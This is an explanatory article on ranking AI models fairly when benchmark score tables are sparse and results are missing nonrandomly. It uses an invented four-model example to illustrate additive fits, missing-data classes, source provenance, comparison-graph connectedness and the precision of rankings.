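# Ranking AI models fairly when evaluation coverage is sparse and nonrandom

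## How an incomplete table of results produces a wrong ranking

AI developers and outside evaluators measure AI models, such as the language models behind chatbots, with tests. A test (or benchmark) is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Some tests measure skill at mathematics or programming, while others measure safety, such as how reliably a model refuses to help with an attack. No single test covers everything that matters, so to find the best or safest model, people usually combine results from many tests into one ranking.

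A ranking of AI models is based on a score table, with one row per model and one column per test, or benchmark. Many cells are usually empty because leaderboards (public pages that rank models) rarely run every model on every benchmark, as Smola notes in *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026). *Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation* (Himmi, Irurozki and colleagues, 2023) lists some causes: large benchmarks are expensive to run, some systems are private, and some datasets are incomplete or too sensitive to share. A table's coverage is the share of its cells that hold a result, and it can be low. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), Zeng and Papailiopoulos could fill only 23.3% of a table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks from public sources, even after dropping the emptiest rows and columns.

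The simplest way to rank models from an incomplete table is to sort them by their available-case average, the mean of each model's scores on the tests it has results for. Himmi and colleagues used this average as their baseline because they found no established method to compare with their own and earlier studies had relied on it. It works on a full table, but Kang (2026) points out in *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* that when results are missing, the average is unbiased only if the gaps are unrelated to the tests' difficulty.

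An incomplete table of results may be sparse, meaning it has too few results to settle the order of the models. It may also be nonrandom, meaning results are missing for a reason, such as weaker models not being run on the harder tests. These problems often occur together, but they affect the ranking differently and need different remedies.

### Four models and three tests

This invented example has four models, A to D, and three safety tests, T1 to T3, on which a higher score means safer. The scores in parentheses were measured but not published.

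| Model | T1 | T2 | T3 | True mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (96) | 81 | 66 | 81 |
| B | 92 | 77 | (62) | 77 |
| C | 88 | (73) | 58 | 73 |
| D | 84 | (69) | (54) | 69 |

The true order is A, B, C, D, and adjacent models are four points apart on every test. T1 is the easiest test and T3 the hardest. Seven of the twelve cells hold a published result, so coverage is 58%.

In the published cells, A averages 73.5 (81 and 66), B averages 84.5 (92 and 77), C averages 73 (88 and 58), and D has a single score of 84. Sorting by average gives B, D, A, C, which puts the safest model, A, third and the least safe, D, second. D's average is 10.5 points higher than A's, although A would score 12 points higher than D on any test they both took.

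All the reported scores here are correct. Readers can't fix the ranking by comparing the models only on tests that all four took, because there are no such tests.

### Comparing models only on the tests they share

A better method compares two models only on tests they both took. A and B both took T2, where A leads by 4. B, C and D all took T1, where B leads C by 4 and D by 8. Setting B at zero puts A at +4, C at −4 and D at −8, which matches the true order and the true distances between the models.

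This arithmetic fits a small statistical model:

score = ability + test ease

Each model has one ability and each test has one ease. The ability is latent, meaning that the analyst can't observe it and infers it from the results. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) also estimates a latent ability for each model, in this case for safety, and the estimates can separate models whose raw scores cluster near the top. On one benchmark, Anthropic Red Team, 67 of 77 models scored above 0.95, but their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06.

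Published scores determine only the differences between abilities, because adding 10 to every ability and subtracting 10 from every test's ease would predict the same scores. The analyst therefore needs a convention, and a convenient one is to make the abilities average zero. A then has ability +6, B +2, C −2 and D −6, and the ease of T1, T2 and T3 is 90, 75 and 60. Adding a model's ability to a test's ease also fills in the empty cells (A on T1 is 6 + 90 = 96), and the four models' means return to 81, 77, 73 and 69.

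We can also compare the difficulty of two tests by looking at one model's scores on both. B scored 15 points higher on T1 than on T2, so T1 is 15 points easier. The research group Epoch AI uses the same logic in its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks, to estimate their relative difficulty wherever models took more than one. According to Epoch AI, the statistical methods behind the index were developed in educational testing to compare students who had taken different exams.

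A and C also both have published scores on T3, where A leads by 8, exactly as the comparisons through B predict (4 + 4). A residual is how far a model's score on a test falls above or below what its ability and the test's difficulty predict. Every residual in the invented table is zero, but real scores never fit this neatly. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) show residuals for real models in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which needs images as well as text, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. They take this as weak evidence that the companies optimize for different strengths.

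Once residuals appear, different routes through the table give different answers, and the analyst has to compromise. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, do this by least squares. For every pair of models that share a test, they square the gap between the observed score difference and the difference in ability, then choose the abilities that minimize the total. Suppose C had scored 55 on T3 instead of 58. The direct comparison would put A ahead of C by 11, while the route through B would still give 8. The least-squares estimate is about 9.9, made up of 5.1 between A and B and 4.8 between B and C, and the order doesn't change. Jiang and colleagues also warn that if the remaining disagreement is large, the data may not support any sensible single ranking.

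Himmi and colleagues recover the true order with a different method. For each test, they consider every complete ordering of the models that is consistent with the published results and average each model's position over those orderings. They then add up each model's average positions across tests. On the invented table (with the 58 restored), the totals are about 5.8 for A, 7.1 for B, 8.3 for C and 8.8 for D, where lower is better. The method ignores the size of score differences, which loses useful information when tests share a scale. But like the additive fit, it never compares one model's score on T1 with another's on T3.

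### Why the average went wrong

Under the additive model, a model's available-case average is its ability plus the mean ease of the tests it has results for. The two parts for each of the four models are as follows.

| Model | Ability | Mean ease of published tests | Available-case average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +6 | 67.5 | 73.5 |
| B | +2 | 82.5 | 84.5 |
| C | −2 | 75 | 73 |
| D | −6 | 90 | 84 |

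The models' abilities span 12 points, but the ease of the published tests spans 22.5, so test ease mostly determines the order. D ranks high because its only published result comes from the easiest test, and A ranks low because its result on that test is missing.

Kang gives a starker example, using a model in which ability and difficulty set the probability of success. One system has ability 2.0 and is tested only on hard items, while another has ability −0.5 and is tested only on easy ones. Each has about a 73% chance of success on its items, so their averages would look the same.

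The additive fit escapes this because the gaps in the invented table followed test difficulty, and the fit has a term for difficulty. It estimates how easy each test is and takes that out before comparing anyone. (It has no such term for a developer's habit of withholding results that came out worse than the model's other scores predict.)

### Sparse is one problem, nonrandom is another

If five cells were empty purely by chance, the averages could still give a wrong order, because some models might happen to be missing their worst results. But this error would not systematically favour any model, and it would tend to shrink as more tests were added with gaps still falling at random. If the table instead had 300 tests, a hundred each like T1, T2 and T3, with the same pattern of gaps, the averages would still be 73.5, 84.5, 73 and 84, and the extra data would make the wrong order look better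 established.

Kang's simulation gives a rough measure of both problems. Kang invented ten systems and ten test items, so that the true order was known, and then removed up to 70% of the cells, either at random or in a pattern tied to item difficulty. Kang then calculated the rank correlation between the estimated order and the true one, which is 1 for a perfect match and around 0 for an unrelated order. With random gaps, the available-case average always scored at least 0.77. With gaps tied to difficulty, it fell as low as 0.24 when 70% of cells were empty and the items differed most in difficulty. A model that estimates ability and difficulty together stayed at or above 0.993 throughout.

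That last figure may overstate how well the method works on real AI models, because Kang generated the data from the same kind of statistical model used to analyse it. The figure shows how well the method does when its assumptions are true, as Kang acknowledges. Real AI models have strengths and weaknesses that a single ability number misses. The collapse of the average is more likely to carry over to real tables, since it requires only tests of unequal difficulty and a lopsided choice among them.

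The simulation also ensured some overlap by giving every system results on at least two items and every item results from at least three systems. The invented table meets neither condition, because D has only one published result and T2 and T3 each have results from only two models. The fit recovers the right order anyway because the invented scores contain no noise. With noisy scores, a method that corrects for nonrandom coverage can still produce a wrong ranking because coverage is sparse. For example, if D had been lucky on T1 and scored 89 instead of 84, the fit would have placed it above C, with no second result to correct the mistake.

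Random gaps also distort rankings on real benchmarks. Himmi and colleagues deleted scores at random from four collections of language-processing results and compared the new rankings with the originals. Agreement fell as they deleted more. When 5% to 40% of the scores were missing, the correlation was more than 10 points higher with their own method than with averaging.

Whether a few missing results matter depends on where they are. *SlopBench* (2026), a benchmark of repetitive AI writing, averages whatever outputs are available for its eighteen models. Only 1.15% of outputs are missing, but all 232 of them belong to three models, and one of these, GPT-5.6 Luna, has no outputs for six of the 27 workplace-chat scenarios. When *SlopBench* rescored the models using only the scenarios that all of them had completed, seven models in the middle of the table changed rank, each within its published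 margin of uncertainty. The top and bottom of the table did not change. Some of the movement may reflect the smaller set of scenarios. At this level of coverage, the damage is slight and can be checked by discarding incomplete scenarios, but the same check on the invented table would discard all of its results.

### Three kinds of missing data

Statisticians sort gaps by what caused them, using a classification that goes back to a 1976 paper by Donald Rubin.

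Results are missing completely at random when the pattern of empty cells is unrelated to any score, observed or missing. This would happen if a storage fault destroyed a random tenth of an evaluator's results.

Results are missing at random when, given the visible data, the pattern of empty cells does not depend on the unseen scores. For example, an evaluator might run an expensive test only on models that scored above 80 on a cheap one, and publish every result from both. The gaps follow a strict rule, but the results still count as missing at random because the rule depends only on published scores.

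Results are "missing not at random" when a cell's chance of being empty depends on the missing score, even after accounting for the visible data. This happens when a developer runs a safety test, dislikes the score and leaves it out of the launch announcement.

Let Y be the full table of scores, including the unseen ones, and M the pattern of filled and empty cells. If scores are missing completely at random, the probability of M given Y is the same for every Y. If they are missing at random, it may depend on the published scores but not on the unseen ones. If they are missing not at random, it depends on the unseen scores as well. In *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?*, Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013) trace how loosely later authors used these terms, and note that Rubin's original paper did not mention "missing completely at random". They also distinguish Rubin's definition, which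 concerns only the pattern that occurred, from a stronger one that covers every pattern that could have occurred.

Gaps in real results can have visible causes even when nobody has written down a rule for which tests to run. In the discussion of Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a staff member explained that the group tends to evaluate frontier models first, so coverage of smaller models is spottier. The missing scores are missing at random if a model's size and standing fully explain which tests it lacks and the analysis takes both into account. They might not be missing at random if the group also skipped small models that it privately expected to do badly on a particular test.

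The middle category, missing at random, matters most in practice. *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (2018) describes it as the weakest simple condition under which an analyst can ignore the cause of the gaps and still draw correct inferences. This applies to methods that model the scores properly, as the additive fit does for the invented table, but not to the available-case average, which ignores what the observed scores show about test difficulty. The condition can't be tested, because checking it would require the missing scores. The seven published cells in the invented table would look the same whether D's developer ran only the easiest test to save money or ran all three and withheld two poor results.

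### What "fair" means

Here, a ranking is fair if a model's rank does not depend on which of its results were published. This is an old requirement in measurement. Georg Rasch, a Danish statistician who worked on educational tests, wanted a comparison of two objects to come out the same whichever of the available instruments were used. In *An Informal Report*, he treated this as a form of objectivity.

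The available-case average fails the demand and gives developers an incentive to withhold low scores. If D's developer published the two missing scores, D's average would drop from 84 to 69 and its rank would fall from second place to last, though the model had not changed. Under the additive fit, the same two scores would leave D's estimated ability at −6 and its rank at fourth. With noisy scores, a new result would shift the estimate somewhat, and it should, because it carries new information about the model. A fair method only has to keep the ease of the chosen test from shifting the estimate.

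## Recording which results exist and which do not

The invented table shows the missing scores in parentheses, but real tables don't show them at all. Before fitting anything, an analyst therefore has to fix the models, settings, tests and weights for the ranking, then collect every published score with its source, and finally record a reason for each remaining blank. Choosing the tests before looking at the scores helps keep the analyst from drifting towards tests on which a favourite model does well.

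### Models, settings, tests and weights

A model's name is not enough to identify a row of the table, because the same model can score differently depending on how long it reasons or whether it can use tools before answering. For their score-prediction system BenchPress, Zeng and Papailiopoulos keep one setting per model, usually the one its developer features most prominently. *Balance of Benchmarks* (Lin and Lin, 2026) gives each setting its own row in WildScores, its collection of developer-reported scores, which has 354 rows from 316 groups of releases.

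Test names are ambiguous too. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) traces a reported GPT-5 score of 0.994 on MATH to the company Artificial Analysis's results for accuracy on one part of MATH-500, a shorter version of the benchmark. The name of a metric can also cover several quantities. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of computing perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The model Llama-2-7B scores 5.47 when its total error is averaged over tokens (words and fragments of words) and 8.79 when the same error is averaged over whole words.

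For a safety ranking, the analyst also has to decide which tests count as safety tests. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) includes hallucination tests, which check whether a model makes things up, while Zeng and Papailiopoulos put them in a separate category. Developers' labels are a poor guide because they are inconsistent. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) found that only 53.7% of release announcements presented LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, as a test of coding. Others listed it under reasoning or agent skills, and some developers changed the label from one release to the next.

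Equal weights give extra influence to any ability that has many tests. When Lin and Lin added copies of existing benchmarks to WildScores, models moved 1.95 places on average under equal weights, and 0.63 places under a scheme that gives less weight to benchmarks with similar descriptions. Missing results complicate this scheme. If three near-identical tests each carry a third of a normal weight, the ability they measure gets only a third of its full weight for a model with a result on just one of them. Lin and Lin therefore recalculate the weights for each model from the tests that have results for it.

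### Where each score came from

Every Eval Ever, the shared repository that Batzner and colleagues describe, covers 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. Each record shows who ran the test (the developer, an outside party or the contributor of the record) and whether the score came from a test run or was copied from a page. It also has fields for the settings and the metric. Unknown settings are left unknown instead of being filled in with defaults.

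These details can explain large disagreements. Published scores for LLaMA 65B on the knowledge test MMLU include both 63.7 and 48.8 because different software ran the test. The repository keeps both scores. Such details are often missing, though. In the repository, 98% of rows lack a record of which service ran the model.

The record should also point to the original measurement, because a developer's report may copy its scores for rival models from elsewhere. An analyst who counts every appearance of a score could then mistake one measurement copied three times for three that agree. In *The novelty exposed*, Türkoğlu (2026) examined a random sample of 40 technical reports on open-weight models and found that developers had rerun the rival models under one setup in only eight. Two language models coded the reports independently, and a third settled their disagreements.

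A recorded score of zero can be a missing result. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on fourteen benchmarks from HELM, a public evaluation suite, and compared their results with the official ones. On one reasoning benchmark, the official outputs from Pythia, an open model, were empty and had been scored as zero. In the rerun, Pythia gave answers and scored low, but above zero. The official zero came from a fault in running the model, so the analyst should record it as a failed run.

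### Giving each blank a reason

Six codes cover most blanks. Each has different consequences for what the analyst can assume about the unseen score.

| Reason | Example | What the analyst can assume |
|---|---|---|
| Test did not exist yet | A model from January 2024 and a mathematics contest from 2026 | The gap follows from dates, which are visible |
| Not applicable | A text-only model and a test that uses images | There is no unseen score |
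| No access | An outside evaluator and a private model | Depends on why access is closed |
| Not run | A test that costs too much | Harmless if cost decided it, but not if the evaluator expected a bad score |
| Run but unpublished | A developer's report that mentions a test and gives no score | The score itself may be the reason for the gap |
| Unknown | No document mentions the model and test together | Any of the above is possible |

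Release dates explain only some missing results. When OpenAI released the 0125 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo in January 2024, nobody could have run it on AIME 2026, a mathematics contest held two years later. Someone with access to the model could run that test now, so the dates don't explain why a current leaderboard lacks the score. The analyst should therefore record when each source appeared, as well as when each model and test did.

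A "not applicable" cell should stay empty, because imputation, which fills a blank with a predicted score, makes sense only if there is a score to predict. The other codes help show whether a score is missing at random. Scores that are missing because a fixed budget covered only the cheapest tests meet that condition if the analysis accounts for the tests' cost, but scores withheld because they were embarrassing do not.

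A sensible rule is to code a blank as "unknown" unless a document supports another reason. All five blanks in the invented table are in fact "run but unpublished", but outsiders can't see that. If D's developer stated that it had run T2 but gave no figure, the analyst could code that cell as "run but unpublished" but would have to leave the other four as "unknown".

Developers run more tests than they publish. Zeng and Papailiopoulos describe the scores reported at release as a small fraction of the evaluations run during development, although many of those evaluations concern earlier versions of the model. Baack and colleagues also expect internal test suites to be larger than the published selection. Neither group counts the withheld results. A public plan made before testing would help an outsider tell a withheld result from a test that nobody ran. Reuel and colleagues' records include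 a field for a link to such a plan, but it was empty for all 635 benchmarks they examined. An honest record of public results is therefore likely to have many entries coded "unknown".

### How sparse the public record is

Coverage is low in collections that rely mainly on what developers choose to report. Zeng and Papailiopoulos started from launch posts, technical reports and other official documents, then filled gaps from leaderboards. Lin and Lin built WildScores from developers' reports alone. As a denser reference, they used results from Artificial Analysis, which runs its own comparisons of AI models.

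| Collection | Models or settings | Tests | Scores | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BenchPress, May 2026 | 188 | 316 | 4,493 | 7.6% |
| The same after filtering | 84 | 133 | 2,604 | 23.3% |
| BenchPress, August 2026 | 283 | 712 | 8,713 | 4.3% |
| The same after filtering | 129 | 253 | 4,905 | 15.0% |
| WildScores | 354 | 148 | 5,371 | 10.3% |
| Artificial Analysis | 605 | 14 | 5,441 | 64.2% |

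Between May and August, the number of scores in BenchPress almost doubled, but coverage fell from 7.6% to 4.3%. The number of benchmarks more than doubled, and each new one adds a column that starts almost empty. Waiting for more results will not make the table fuller if new benchmarks keep arriving faster than evaluators can run them on existing models.

The Artificial Analysis table is much fuller, but it has only 14 tests. These percentages are also only roughly comparable, because coverage depends on which models and benchmarks a collection includes. WildScores, for example, had already excluded models and benchmarks with too few scores before Lin and Lin calculated its 10.3%.

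The gaps are also uneven across subjects. The filtered May version of BenchPress has 26 benchmarks for agents and tool use, 23 for mathematics and 21 for programming. Only one has "safety" in its name, and five more concern hallucination and factual accuracy. An overall ranking from this table would therefore mostly reflect capability. The filter may have removed some safety tests, since it drops any benchmark with results for fewer than eight models, and a test that one developer runs only on its own models can easily have fewer than that.

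Low coverage would matter less if developers reported the same few tests. Baack and colleagues recorded the benchmarks that eleven developers mentioned when announcing 139 model releases in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks they found, 146 (63.2%) came up in only one developer's announcements and 89 (38.5%) in only one release. The most popular, the mathematics contest AIME 2025, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements they analysed, and the fifteenth most popular appeared in 16.0%. For most of these benchmarks, the announcements alone therefore can't be used to compare one developer's models with another's.

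The study by Baack and colleagues covers announcements and company blogs from a single year, and 27 of the 139 releases highlighted no benchmark. It leaves out model cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's design, uses and test results, so a benchmark that looks exclusive to one developer may appear in another's model card. The omission matters especially for safety, because model cards are, as Baack and colleagues acknowledge, an important place for developers to disclose safety results. The figures show how fragmented the advertised results are, but developers' safety testing could overlap more or less than the advertised results do.

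Mamirov and colleagues checked which topics were covered in 100 model cards from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Over 90% of the cards described the model's architecture, its evaluation metrics and the computing power it needed. About 65% covered safety evaluation and about 60% covered bias and fairness. Only interpretability, which concerns how well people can understand a model's inner workings, fell below half, at about 20%. According to a caption in the paper, safety-critical topics often appear in fewer than half of the cards, but most of the figures in the text are higher.

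Roughly a third of the cards therefore had nothing on safety evaluation. Many of the others mentioned safety only briefly, so the share with numerical safety scores must be lower than the remaining two-thirds. Counting a card's safety section as a filled cell would overstate coverage.

### Most scores have only one source

When a model has results on a benchmark, they usually come from only one party, either the developer or an outside evaluator, so they can't be checked against a second party's results. Reuel and colleagues combined records from Every Eval Ever with descriptions of the benchmarks and found that 98.2% of 49,865 model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party.

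When several organisations reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 groups (51.9%). The paper also gives a rate of 7.2% among all model-benchmark pairs with more than one reporting party. The two rates are calculated over different units, so the first does not show that half of all repeated results disagree. The 5% threshold also does not account for chance variation between runs. Neither rate can be used to estimate how many of the scores reported by only one organisation are wrong, because models and tests that attract several evaluators may not be typical.

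In the same audit, developers were the only source for just 0.8% of results on safety benchmarks, where outside reports were more common, compared with 15.1% on agent benchmarks. However, the audit draws on logs from evaluation software, leaderboards and community contributions, so it could miss safety results that appear only in a developer's own documents and so understate developers' share.

### Dropping models with few results

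An analyst may want to discard the emptiest rows and columns of a table that is 7.6% full. Zeng and Papailiopoulos first merged duplicate versions of models and benchmarks, which left 181 models. They then required at least 15 results per model and eight models per benchmark. Dropping a model can push a benchmark below its minimum, and vice versa, so they repeated the process until every remaining model and benchmark qualified. The filtering removed 97 models and raised coverage to 23.3% without adding any results.

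They describe other thresholds as equally reasonable, but the choice greatly affects which models get a rank. Requiring 20 results per model and 12 models per benchmark leaves 41 models, and raising the minimum per benchmark from 12 models to 16 leaves none.

The same thing happens in the invented table. If the analyst requires two results per model, D drops out because it has only one, and coverage rises from 58% to 67%. The ranking then omits the least safe model instead of placing it last. If the analyst instead requires results from three models per test and one result per model, only T1 qualifies, and A, the safest model, drops out because its T1 score is missing. Requiring two results per model and three models per test empties the table, because losing D leaves T1 with only two models.

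A filter can also let a developer with poor results avoid a low rank by publishing too few of them to qualify. It may exclude models from small developers too, simply because fewer people have tested them. In WildScores, one rule that requires three scores from a selected group of ten benchmarks leaves only 127 of the 354 configurations.

The usual accuracy checks won't reveal this problem, because they cover only the models left after filtering. In BenchPress, a typical prediction missed by 4.63 points under the chosen filter and by 3.83 points under a stricter one that required 16 models per benchmark. Zeng and Papailiopoulos attribute such improvements to removing sparsely observed rows and columns. The lower error reflects an easier table and doesn't measure accuracy on the models that the filter removed.

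Evidence also supports keeping benchmarks that have results for only a few models. Lin and Lin ranked the same models twice, once using up to ten selected benchmarks and once using the full WildScores pool. They hid groups of related benchmarks and checked how well each ranking matched the order of the models on the hidden ones. Under their method, the average rank correlation was 0.804 with the selected benchmarks and 0.839 with the full pool, a gain of 0.035 (95% confidence interval 0.018 to 0.052). The gain is modest, but it can't come from excluding models that are hard to rank, because both rankings included the same models.

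Keeping every model in the published list and marking those with too little evidence as unranked is safer than filtering them out. The list should give the number of results for each model and explain why any are missing. If the analyst does filter, repeating the analysis with several thresholds will show whether the order of the remaining models depends on the threshold.

### Preferring the developer's figure

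When sources disagree about a score, the analyst needs a rule for choosing one. BenchPress uses the developer's launch post first, then its system card (a longer report on the model's abilities and risks), its technical report, its Hugging Face page and, last, independent leaderboards. It stores the rejected scores alongside the chosen one. A sample record lists GPT-5.2's score on AIME 2025 as 100, from OpenAI's announcement, and keeps a 99 from a model card as an alternative.

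This rule has some advantages, since developers' figures are often available first and developers know how to run their own models. Outside evaluators make mistakes too, as the empty Pythia outputs show. The rule also matters less for BenchPress, which aims to predict roughly where a model will score, than for a ranking, where an error of a few points can reverse the order of two neighbouring models.

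The main danger is that developers can choose favourable conditions for their own models. Zeng and Papailiopoulos acknowledge that developers' scores may be too high, and note that changing the evaluation software can move a score by more than five points.

Suppose an outside evaluator runs B, C and D on T1 under the same conditions and gets 92, 88 and 84, while C's developer reports 94 from a more favourable setup. Under BenchPress's rule, C's score becomes 94 while B and D keep the evaluator's scores. The least-squares fit that compares models on shared tests then puts C half a point above B, although B scored four points higher on T1 under the same conditions. Coverage is still 58%, so the analyst could not detect the problem by looking at which results are missing.

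Developers' figures also tend to come with less information about how they were obtained. Reuel and colleagues compared 180 model-benchmark pairs for which both the developer and an outside party had reported results. Developers' records filled none of the basic fields needed to repeat the test, while outside records filled only 16.6% of them. Always using the developer's score therefore tends to replace a better-documented score with a worse-documented one.

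It is hard to tell how much of BenchPress depends on developers' own figures. The paper states in one place that about half of its scores come from outside the model's developer, and in another that about four in five come from the developer's materials. This is another reason to record each score's source separately from the score.

For ranking, it makes more sense to prefer the source that tested the most models under the same conditions, whether a developer or an outsider. The analyst can then repeat the ranking with developers' figures wherever they exist. If two models change places, their order depends on which source the analyst uses, and the analyst should mark it as unsettled in the published ranking.

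## Checking whether the models can be compared at all

Before fitting anything, an analyst should check whether the recorded results link the models to one another. This can be seen in a comparison graph, where each model is a point and a line joins any two models that share a test. The graph is connected if every model can be reached from every other by following the lines. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of a standard method for ranking from paired comparisons, describes connectedness as a necessary condition for a global ranking.

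In the invented table, T1 joins B, C and D to one another, T2 joins A to B, and T3 joins A to C. A and D share no test, but a path through B or C joins them, so the graph is connected.

For a large table, a short search does the same job. The analyst starts from any model, marks every model that shares a test with it, then every model that shares a test with one of those, and continues until no new models turn up. The marked models form one connected part. If any models remain unmarked, the analyst repeats the search from one of them. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of search before fitting their rankings in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*.

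A line should join two models in the graph only if both were given the same version of a test under comparable conditions. The analyst also has to check again that the graph is connected after excluding any results, because removing one doubtful score can split it into separate groups.

### What happens when the graph splits

Suppose developers had withheld three more results from the invented table: B's on T1, and A's and C's on T3. Four scores would remain.

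| Model | T1 | T2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | | 81 |
| B | | 77 |
| C | 88 | |
| D | 84 | |

A beats B by 4 points and C beats D by 4, but no test links the two pairs. Under the additive model (score = ability + test ease), A's lead over C equals how much easier T1 is than T2, minus 7 points. If the tests are equally easy, C is 7 points better than A. If T1 is 15 points easier, A is 8 points better than C. Both assumptions fit all four scores exactly. Adding more questions to T1 and T2 would not help, because no model took both tests.

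In a connected table, one convention, such as setting the average ability to zero, is enough to fix every ability. If the table has two separate parts, that convention leaves the gap between them undetermined, and each further part adds another undetermined gap.

Software may return a full ranking anyway. Many programs add a penalty for abilities far from zero, or a prior, which is an assumption about which abilities are plausible, made before seeing the results. In the split table, a very light penalty on abilities gives A and C about +2 each, and B and D about −2 each. A ties with C because the penalty centres each pair on zero, which amounts to assuming that the pairs are equally good on average. If the penalty instead pulls the tests towards being equally easy, the order becomes C, D, A, B. Both rankings come from the same four scores, so the choice of penalty determines how the pairs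 compare.

A prior based on real evidence is easier to defend. For example, an analyst might know that T1 is about 15 points easier because several older models were scored on both tests. But then those scores belong in the table, where they would connect the graph and readers could check them.

### A stricter condition for wins and losses

Some evaluations record only which of two models gave the better answer. Analysts usually fit such data with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of a win depends only on the difference between the two abilities. A unique and finite best fit exists if and only if, for every way of splitting the models into two groups, at least one model in each group has beaten a model in the other. This requirement, called the Zermelo–Ford condition, is stricter than having a connected graph. Ernst Zermelo introduced the Bradley–Terry model in 1929, and, as Fang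 and colleagues recount, Lester Ford showed in 1957 that the condition is both necessary and sufficient.

It can fail with just three models. Suppose X has beaten Y twice and Z twice, while Y and Z have each beaten the other once. Every pair has met, so every model is directly linked to every other in the graph. But if X forms one group and Y and Z the other, no model in the second group has beaten X.

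The standard fit uses the abilities that make the observed results most probable. It gives Y and Z equal abilities, so only X's lead over them remains to be estimated.

| X's lead | Chance that X wins one match | Chance that X wins all four |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 29% |
| 3 | 95% | 82% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 97% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 99.98% |

A larger lead for X always fits the results better, so X's estimate runs to infinity. Here X is still clearly first, and only the size of its lead is unknown. But if a fourth model, W, has beaten Z twice and never met X or Y, its estimate also runs to infinity, and the results don't determine which of the two unbeaten models is better. A single loss by X to Y would make X's estimate finite, but W's would still run to infinity.

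A penalty produces finite numbers here as well, but their size depends on the penalty's strength. With a common form of penalty at a standard setting, X's lead in the three-model example is about 1.3, which implies a 78% chance of beating Y. A penalty ten times weaker raises the lead to about 3.0 and the chance to 95%, and one a hundred times weaker than the standard raises them to 4.8 and 99%.

Chaudhury, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Consistency in LLM Logical Reasoning via Structural Uncertainty*, used a design that always fails the condition. They had a language model judge pairs of its own answers to a question, using only enough pairs to connect all the answers. With one verdict per pair, removing any comparison splits the answers into two groups, only one of which has beaten the other. They added a penalty and tried different strengths. Their results were worse with stronger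 penalties than the one they chose and stable with weaker ones. That is reassuring for their purpose of measuring how much the rankings varied between repeated trials, but it doesn't show that the distances between the answers came from the verdicts.

An additive fit to a score table doesn't need the stricter condition, because score differences show how large a lead is. An 8-point lead on a shared test is evidence against a 100-point lead, whereas winning four comparisons out of four is compatible with any large lead.

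### Long paths make imprecise comparisons

If the graph is connected, any two models can be compared, but the comparison may be too imprecise to use. An analogy with electrical circuits shows how precision depends on the graph's shape. *Network meta-analysis and random walks* (Davies, Papakonstantinou and colleagues, 2021) explains the analogy for medical trials and credits it to a 2012 paper by Gerta Rücker. Each comparison acts as a resistor whose resistance is the variance of the estimated difference (the square of its standard error). Variances add along a path, as resistances do in series, and separate paths combine as resistors do in parallel. The variance of the estimated difference between two models is then the effective resistance between them, meaning the resistance of the whole circuit measured between those two points.

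Take five models in a chain, with independent comparisons between neighbours that each have a variance of 4. The difference between the two ends has a variance of 4 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 16, so its standard error is 4 points. Now add one direct comparison of the ends, also with a variance of 4. The two routes combine as

1 / (1/16 + 1/4) = 3.2

and the standard error falls to about 1.8. A true gap of 5 points between the ends would be hard to tell from noise before the extra comparison and fairly clear after it.

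The other pairs benefit too, because the chain has become a ring. The variance falls from 4 to 3.2 for neighbours and from 8 to 4.8 for models two steps apart in the original chain. The ring also helps reveal errors, because each pair now has two routes whose results can be compared. In the chain, each pair had only one route, so an error in one comparison would go unnoticed.

Adding a comparison never increases the effective resistance between any two models. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (Han, Luo and Xu, 2026) proves this result, known as Rayleigh's monotonicity principle, as a step towards its own results. The principle concerns only precision, so a biased comparison, such as one that uses a developer's flattering score, can still make the estimates less accurate.

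For a score table, the circuit should include the tests as points, with one resistor for each published score. A graph of the models alone can make the evidence look stronger than it is. In the invented table, such a graph connects D to both B and C, but both connections depend on D's single score on T1. With the tests included, A, B and C lie on a ring (A, T2, B, T1, C, T3 and back to A), and one line connects D to T1. If every score has an independent error with a variance of 4, the estimated differences in ability have these variances.

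| Pair | Seven published scores | All twelve scores |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| C and D | 7.3 | 2.7 |
| A and D | 10.0 | 2.7 |

A and D are 12 points apart, so the fit is unlikely to reverse their order even with a variance of 10. C and D are only 4 points apart. If the errors are normally distributed, a fit to the published scores would put C and D in the wrong order about 7% of the time, compared with under 1% for a fit to the full table.

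### Theory and simulation for larger graphs

For win-loss data on many models, older theory mostly assumed tidy graphs, such as those in which every pair has the same chance of being compared. Real graphs are lumpier, with a few popular models in most of the comparisons. Han and colleagues removed that assumption in October 2026. With n models, they showed that the error in the estimated difference between models i and j is, up to a constant factor, at most

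√(Rᵢⱼ · log n) + (log n)² / λ₂

Rᵢⱼ is the effective resistance between the two models when each match is treated as a resistor of the same size. The other quantity, λ₂, is the spectral gap, which measures how well connected the whole graph is and is close to zero when the graph nearly splits in two. A pair with many direct matches can therefore still lack a good guarantee if the rest of the graph is poorly connected. With high probability, the bound holds for all pairs at once if the abilities stay within a bounded range and λ₂ grows faster than (log n)².

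The result also applies to evaluations that pick pairs at random. If every pair's chance of selection is well above (log n)²/n, all the estimated differences approach the true ones as n grows, no matter how much those chances vary between pairs.

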